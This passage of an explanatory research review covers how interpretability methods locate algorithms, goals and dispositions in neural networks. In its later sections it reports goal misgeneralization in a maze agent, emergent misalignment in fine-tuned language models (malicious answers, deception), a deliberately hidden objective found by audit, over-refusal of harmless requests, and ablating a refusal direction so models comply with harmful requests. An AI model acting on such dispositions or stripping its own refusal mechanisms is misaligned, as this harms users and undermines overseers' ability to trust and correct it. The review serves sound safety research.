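These assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers proved the second for transformers with random weights, and in a small trained network they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

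If the assumptions hold, some alignment map gives the algorithm an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. The proof constructs this map in two steps. The first translates ordinary activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, the activation for input 2 could become (2, 2), and the activation for input 5 could become (5, 5). Suppose the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. Replacing input 2's first coordinate with input 5's gives (5, 2). No input produces this pair, so the map can be defined to translate it back into any unused activation.

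The second step makes that choice. The pair (5, 2) identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output on input 2 with the variable's value from input 5. The map then translates the pair into an activation that makes the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many, so every pair can have its own and the map stays reversible. The fifth assumption covers swaps that leave the pair unchanged, such as (2, 2).

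The resulting map is a huge lookup table. It carries out the algorithm itself and gives the network a state that leads to the right answer. The same construction works for any algorithm that solves the task, so perfect IIA with an unrestricted map is no evidence of which one the network uses.

### A location that disappears

The researchers tested how far this happens with maps that can be trained in practice. They used the equality task from the original DAS study, which had found a relation for each pair of objects in the first layer but not in the third. They compared sets of individual neurons, rotations, and a non-linear map made from a ten-layer reversible neural network, and measured IIA on new inputs.

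IIA again dropped sharply by the third layer with rotations, but it was close to perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the relations are available early and then disappear, while one using the non-linear map would find them in every layer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the difference with a circuit that takes two pairs of objects. D₁ stores whether the first pair matches, and D₂ stores the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. The circuit outputs D₂, and nothing reads D₁. The final answer is true exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so D₁ and D₂ together determine whether the second pair matches. A non-linear map can therefore translate (D₁, D₂) into whether each pair matches.

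Suppose both pairs match, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1. Swapping in a first pair that doesn't match changes the translated relations from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The map turns these back into D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, and the circuit outputs "false", as the algorithm predicts. But the map computes the new D₂ by comparing the two relations, a step the circuit doesn't have. A third layer that held the answer and a leftover trace of the first relation could pass the test in the same way.

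A search for a non-linear map can fail even when the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. A third algorithm, whose variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55% even on the training data. The map could apparently memorize a small lookup table but not a large one.

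### Networks that cannot do the task

In the equality task, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% by chance.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models on the task from the GPT-2 small experiments, which is to name the person who receives something. Their causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map could also align the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at all four sizes, and training reduced it in the two smallest models.

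The fifth assumption fails for these models, but IIA measures accuracy only on runs with a swap. The map can determine the state that a swap produces, even if the model can't solve the task.

Training the largest model reduced how complex the map had to be to reach high IIA. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

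This is a good reason to take rotations more seriously than deep non-linear maps. The researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may do part of the task.

In these tests, the sentences were new but the names were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the random network and the trained one came apart:

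| 410M model | Rotation, same names | Eight-layer map, same names | Non-linear map, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Falls short | Near-perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Close to perfect | Near-perfect | Perfect |

Rotations also did reasonably well on new names in the trained model. The map for the random network had probably memorized facts about particular names, whereas the trained network treats names uniformly, which a map can use. Testing on new sentences did not reveal this difference.

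A random-network baseline can also be misleadingly low if the map isn't trained for long enough. For the smallest random Pythia model, the map's loss stayed flat for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly after about step 6,000. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the random network couldn't be aligned.

### A network with a known algorithm

In most experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes one where the researchers did know, because they had trained the network to use it. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms give the same answers:

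- The first checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match, checks whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and returns true if either check succeeds.
- The second checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and returns true if pair 2 matches as well.

The researchers made swaps in the second layer during training and adjusted the weights until the outputs followed one of the two algorithms. They then froze the network and searched it for both algorithms. In a network trained on the first algorithm, rotations gave that algorithm a perfect IIA and the second about 0.75. In a network trained on the second, rotations gave the second a perfect IIA and the first about 0.65. With the non-linear map, this difference almost vanished in both networks.

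This is the clearest evidence against unrestricted maps, because the researchers could no longer use the non-linear map to identify an algorithm they had built in. The results also support comparing rival algorithms when using rotations, because the wrong algorithm scored 0.75, which could be mistaken for partial success.

### The case for linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes that networks store variables linearly, which could be false. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among other things. These studies substantially support the assumption, although most of them looked only for linear structure.

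Small recurrent networks are a known exception. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction stores the symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. For example, suppose A points along (1, 0), B points along (0, 1), and each later position is ten times smaller. The sequence AB then sums to (1, 0.1), and AA sums to (1.1, 0). Both positions use the same two directions, so no linear subspace contains the second symbol alone. A search restricted to rotations would wrongly suggest that the network has no separate variable for the second symbol.

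Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Later work weakened the evidence for an apparent case in a smaller model, trained on the board game Othello, by finding a linear description of the board. Some features need several dimensions, but a linear subspace can hold them. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models.

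### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Linear maps can also give misleading explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Replacing the value for "man" along the combined direction with the value for "woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

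The arithmetic depends on how flexible the linear map is. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction. A general invertible linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w, as long as r · w = 1:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

Let the first coordinate be gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and the second be number, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The state for "man" is (−1, −1) and the state for "woman" is (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap adds 2 × (1, 1) to the state for "man", which gives (1, 1) and changes the verb to "are". A rotation that mixes the coordinates equally adds (1, 1), which moves number halfway, to 0. The rotation could complete the change if the gender neuron had a wider range.

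Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the illusion in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, except that the direction that changes the output is one the model uses all the time, and it represents a different concept from the direction that supplies the signal. In the example, the swapped state (1, 1) is also the ordinary state for "women", so a check for unnatural activations would not detect the problem.

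Other checks would catch this parasite. Patching the whole state from "woman" into "man" leaves the verb as "is", so the learned swap has an effect that patching the whole state does not. Swapping between two feminine singular nouns also leaves "is" unchanged, although the made-up rule predicts "are". Parasites are harder to detect when the model's normal behaviour already fits the proposed algorithm, because these checks may then give the expected results.

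Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in trained models, for both syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature, even with linear maps.

### Many explanations of one small network

Explanations can be non-unique even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they looked for explanations in two ways.

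The first was to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

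The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for it among the neurons, which is closer to what DAS does. They listed 56 logical formulas for XOR that were simple enough for a network of this depth, and tested two of them. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for both formulas, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

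These counts overstate how different the explanations are, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Richer behaviour might therefore reduce the number in larger models too, but nobody can enumerate the explanations there to check. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out.

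*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that if an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, it is also an abstraction of reversible redescriptions of that network. These redescriptions can divide the same state into different variables, so the match alone doesn't establish which division is right.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Non-uniqueness is a bigger concern for someone who wants to remove a variable, because finding one of 159 perfect mappings doesn't show whether the others would survive the removal.

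### Which maps should count

Philosophers debated a similar question long before interpretability research. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, the claim that a system carries out a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The 2025 theorem is a stronger version of the triviality argument because its mappings satisfy such causal requirements and still fit every algorithm.

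Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. They are willing to allow every reversible map, because a researcher can use even a complicated one to control the network in the algorithm's terms. By this standard, the circuit with D₁ and D₂ does implement the two-relation algorithm. They think people resist this conclusion because the algorithm explains the circuit poorly, and they treat explanation as a separate question from implementation.

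Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing two relations, they should also be able to solve it with arrows once they can tell up from down. A lookup table for shapes and faces makes no prediction about arrows. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further training, which a map fitted to its current behaviour may fail to do.

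This is the best reply to the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The experiment with new names supports the reply, because the trained network's alignment still worked on those names and the random network's didn't. But generalization comes in degrees. In the equality task, the non-linear map worked on unseen inputs even when the network was random, so an ordinary held-out test wasn't demanding enough. The defence also weakens the claim that matters for measurement, because if every reversible map counts, "the network implements this algorithm" no longer implies that the algorithm's variables have a definite location.

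### Reporting accuracy against complexity

A claim about where a variable is represented should therefore name the class of maps used to locate it. "Using rotations, we found this variable in layer 1 but not in layer 3" is clearer than "the variable is in layer 1", which omits an assumption that could reverse the result. Researchers can show how the result depends on the class of maps by plotting IIA for individual neurons, rotations and increasingly complex non-linear maps. They can then repeat each measurement on a random network with the same architecture, giving the map the same training budget.

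Suppose rotations reach an IIA of 0.9 in the trained network and 0.5 in the random one, while an eight-layer map reaches 1.0 in both. Only the rotations reveal structure that training produced, even though the eight-layer map scores higher. If the trained network scores higher than the random one only with a moderately complex map, the network may represent the variable non-linearly. Testing that map on new names or objects would show whether it had memorized its examples.

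No rule determines how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and proposed several remedies, including control tasks and penalties for complexity, but didn't agree on one. Comparison with a random network also can't reveal every false location. The parasite in the gender example depends on a direction that controls verb number, which a model learns in training. A random network would probably lack that direction and score poorly, so the trained network's parasite would look like a real discovery.

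## What searches for goals inside networks have found

Where researchers find a network's goal depends on what they count as a goal and on the units and alignment maps they use. They have looked for four things: the target of a goal, an evaluation of outcomes, a planning computation, and a general disposition to behave in some way. Only some of these are objectives, and some networks may not have an objective.

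### Four things a study may have located

Suppose a network moves a mouse through a maze, and it earned a reward in training whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese.

| What a study may locate | Example in the maze | What changing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which square has the cheese | Send the mouse to a different square |
| Evaluation | How good it is to end up at the cheese, compared with other places | Make the mouse go for a different kind of outcome |
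| Planning computation | Working out a route | Make the mouse better or worse at getting where it is going |
| Disposition | A tendency to keep moving | Change behaviour in many situations at once |

The evaluation comes closest to an objective, because it determines which outcome the network aims for. A target is only part of an objective, because a network can represent the cheese's location without heading for it. A planning computation can serve many objectives, just as a route planner works for any destination. A disposition may not involve outcomes at all. For example, a language model that gives reckless advice on every subject isn't necessarily trying to cause any outcome.

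The mouse's behaviour could also come from several heuristics, such as "go towards cheese that is close by" and "otherwise go up and to the right". These rules would often lead the mouse to the cheese, but no part of the network would represent how good it is to reach it. The objective would then be an observer's summary of the behaviour, so it would make no sense to ask how many neurons store it.

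### A maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real network of this kind. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that it earns more reward. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

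Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps. They conclude that the network has several goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A simple heuristic would also explain this result. In a maze full of walls, the straight-line distance is a poor guide to how long the trip will take, so a network that weighed effort against reward should mostly ignore it.

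The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 whose activity marked the cheese's location. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

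Setting a single neuron in one of these channels to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though places far from its usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Mini and colleagues measured success as the probability, averaged over steps, that the network would take the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, this probability was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

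Changing one of the layer's 32,768 neurons is enough to influence where the mouse goes, but the goal isn't represented in that neuron alone. The network normally uses at least eleven channels and some mechanisms that the researchers didn't find. Mini and colleagues describe its goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

The eleven channels encode a target. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector set how much the network valued cheese, adding it should have made the network seek cheese more often, unless that value was already at its maximum.

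The channels also correspond to the goal the designers intended. Mini and colleagues found a vector for the unintended goal, the top-right corner. Adding it made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to. They didn't identify a set of channels for the corner.

### Plans without a visible evaluation

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that plays Sokoban well and solves more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move.

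In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board, and their combined predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. A probe given only the activations at one square did almost as well as one also given those at neighbouring squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the matching place in its grid. The probes worked about equally well in all three layers, so the plan is localized by position but spread across layers.

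Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They showed that changing the represented plan could steer the agent. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes from examples, such as a plan that starts with an appealing but impossible route and then switches to a longer one that works.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to change a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted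 success with any of the three alternative directions. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time.

They found much less evidence of search. They tried and failed to train a probe to find the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't explicitly compare plans. Low confidence is appropriate because the network could use a value that their probe wasn't designed to find. When they stopped forcing the network to follow a poor plan, it usually formed a better one, so some part of the computation favours good plans even if no single variable represents their value.

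Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later located the plan without needing probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and found that individual channels hold parts of the plan. For example, one channel might be active wherever a box will move right. The table shows what they found and how often editing each kind of channel made the agent take a different move that the researchers had chosen.

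| What the channels hold | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Future paths of boxes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future paths of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 | – |
| The next move | 8 | 98.9–99.7% |
| Locations of targets, boxes and the agent | 8 | – |
| No clear label | 21 | – |

The first three rows make up 59 "path channels". To test whether these hold the long-term plan, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current view. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. So the plan aligns with individual channels, which makes it easy to read, but it is spread across more than half of the channels.

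The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights start paths at boxes and targets, and others extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Using this knowledge, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on levels 10 squares wide. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

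This account describes a planning computation in detail, but it includes no variable for how good a finished plan is. The closest thing is the strength of competing paths. The aim of getting boxes onto targets may be built into the weights that start paths at the boxes and targets. If so, searching only the activations for an objective wouldn't find it.

Safety researchers worry about a network that plans towards a different objective from the one it was trained on. Each of the two game-playing networks fits part of this description. The maze network sometimes pursues an unintended goal, but Mini and colleagues don't show that it plans. The Sokoban network plans, but towards the goal its designers intended.

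### A shared direction for misalignment

Research on language models has mostly located dispositions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

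Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four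 open-weight models, where steering one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

The ten features are a shortlist, so their tiny share of the 2.1 million doesn't measure how many features matter. Their effects also differ. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm produced factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model. These features look like styles or characters that a model can adopt, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they represent an outcome the model is trying to reach.

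Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Anthropic's 2025 audit instead tried to identify a hidden objective that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. Such an audit can succeed without showing where the network stores the goal.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the stronger claim that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. They computed each direction as a difference of means, and most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets.

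| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

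The directions are similar when the datasets share a conversational format, and much less similar when one dataset is code. Even the same medical advice gives a rather different direction when written as code. Removing the directions from a model also had different effects. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that one direction works for all models could therefore make a model more misaligned.

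Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the training data's average activations in the model before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to act evil didn't consistently show this pattern. Emergent misalignment therefore varies more from prompt to prompt than a single change of character would.

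Attention heads also show partial sharing. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned the same small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

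| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads account for a large part of the misalignment, but the medical model keeps more than half of it. Some of the remainder could come from MLPs or later heads, which Haseeb and Tahir didn't rank. They tested only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, so the results don't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

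Other researchers doubt that there is one disposition to locate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuning changes several behaviours by different amounts, with deception rising most consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. For example, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect was largely due to a difference in response length. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

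### Preventing a disposition and removing it

A small subspace can be enough to stop a disposition from forming but not enough to remove it later. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) showed this in one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarized these differences with a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

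Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations at different times:

| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size throughout fine-tuning | Almost none (27.5%) |
| Remove the persona subspace after fine-tuning, while the model answers | Fell by about 36% |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Rose from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% |

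The intervention in the first result also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the result is less precise than it looks. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character of any kind. The random subspace was a weak control because it had the same number of dimensions but may have held much less of the activation.

About two-thirds of the misalignment remained when Nadaf removed the subspace after training. The fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing the same behaviour, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights also failed. After one of them, it took no more of the persona signal than before to make the model misaligned again. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions from the edited model, about 97% of them lay inside the subspace that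 the edit was meant to clear. The disposition was compact in the activations, but Nadaf didn't find a compact part of the weights that could be edited to remove it. However, all three edits used similar sets of weight directions, and Nadaf didn't try editing the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights most.

Nadaf derived the persona subspace, which covers code as well as advice, by telling an unmodified model who is speaking. Li and colleagues found low similarities between directions taken from models after harmful fine-tuning. Both results could hold if a model has one general representation of reckless speakers that different kinds of fine-tuning use to different degrees.

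### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the best-known example of a disposition that seemed to be one-dimensional. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction is necessary and sufficient for a chat model to refuse requests. They found the direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They removed it at every layer and token position, so the result concerns one dimension at many sites.

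Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradient descent to search for other directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction can control it. A cone here is a set of perpendicular directions together with every mixture of them in positive amounts.

A cone of directions doesn't necessarily mean several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates is more than 1, and a harmful request produces the state (0.8, 0.8). Adding 2 to either coordinate of a harmless state (0, 0) causes refusal, and setting either coordinate of the harmful state to 0 stops it by lowering the sum to 0.8. Both coordinates pass both tests, as does every direction between them, although the model uses only their sum. If the model instead refuses when either coordinate is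 more than 1, and a harmful request produces (2, 2), there are two separate mechanisms. Adding 2 to either coordinate of the harmless state still causes refusal, but setting one coordinate of the harmful state to 0 doesn't stop it, because the other is still more than 1.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which two directions pass only if intervening on one doesn't change the effect of the other, including through later layers. Perpendicular directions often failed, but the researchers still found several directions that passed. These are better evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are.

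Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, saying a task is beyond the model's abilities, and asking for missing information. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests, and the main difference was in how it refused. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus features specific to one style or subject.

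Removing the refusal directions showed differences between them that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the model still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly.

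Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions it takes to control refusal in two models. They tried one to five dimensions and looked for the point at which adding more stopped helping. One dimension was enough for refusals that safety training had produced, but even five weren't enough when they told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. In one of the models, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent, so they couldn't fairly test larger subspaces.

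This result is less favourable to a single direction than the mixed direction that Joad and colleagues found, possibly because they removed their direction at every layer, while the other team intervened only in the middle third. The kinds of refusal also differed. When a prompt tells a model to refuse everything, refusing may depend on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which is unlikely to fit in a few dimensions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones, although it counted the dimensions along which activations vary, not the directions that affect behaviour.

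Refusal is a disposition, but judging a request harmful is closer to an evaluation. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models have separate directions for the two, with harmfulness appearing at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A search that found only the refusal direction would miss the judgement behind it. However, the harmfulness direction classifies a request, while an objective would also have to rank the outcomes of the model's possible responses.

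## What a defensible claim about where an objective sits requires

Showing that a network's objective sits in a particular place takes much more evidence than showing that a direction turns refusal on and off. Locating an objective means claiming that the network pursues a certain goal, that a certain site determines this, and that no other site would do the same job. Each part of the claim can be wrong while the others are right.

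### "Reach the coin" or "go right"

Suppose a network plays a platform game in which a blue light means that reaching a gem earns a reward, and a red light means that reaching a coin does. In training, the gem can be anywhere in the level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. The network learns to play perfectly. Its goal under a red light could be "reach the coin" or "go right", since both fit its behavior in training.

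The maze network's goal misgeneralization arose from the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of acting are optimal for both. A researcher can't tell which goal an optimal player has by watching it in such an environment, however long they watch.

Suppose the researcher uses DAS to find a direction that represents the current goal. They take a base level with a blue light and a different source level with a red light, and replace the base value along that direction with the source value. If the direction represents the goal, the player should head for the coin instead of the gem in the base level. In every test level the gem is up a ladder, so going for it looks different from going for the coin.

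Suppose the coin is to the player's right in 90 of 100 test pairs and to its left in the other ten. A direction that represents "go right" will send the player right every time. It scores 90% on a test for "reach the coin", but zero on the ten pairs where the two goals require different moves. Adding more pairs with the coin on the right wouldn't help distinguish the two goals, because the player would move right under either one.

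Ten informative pairs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With ten successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 69%. With 100 out of 100, it extends down to 96%. Every test pair should therefore distinguish between the rival goals. The direction might also represent only the player's next move, so the source level's coin should often be on the opposite side from the base level's.

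Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built test pairs in this way. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square, then made a second version of the grid with either the goal or the agent in a different place. They kept only pairs in which no move was optimal in both versions and the model chose an optimal move in each. Requiring the model to choose optimal moves prevents a lack of skill from being mistaken for a different goal.

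Their behavioural tests also show why the list of rival goals should go beyond the obvious two, "reach the goal" and "wander". In grids containing a key that served no purpose, the model was drawn to the key, picking it up in 17% of runs and moving towards it in 75% of its non-optimal moves.

Automated searches might find informative levels that nobody thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that favour levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. These methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly chosen levels. Levels where a substitute goal earns little reward would also make good tests of which goal a direction represents.

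### Saying exactly what the claim covers
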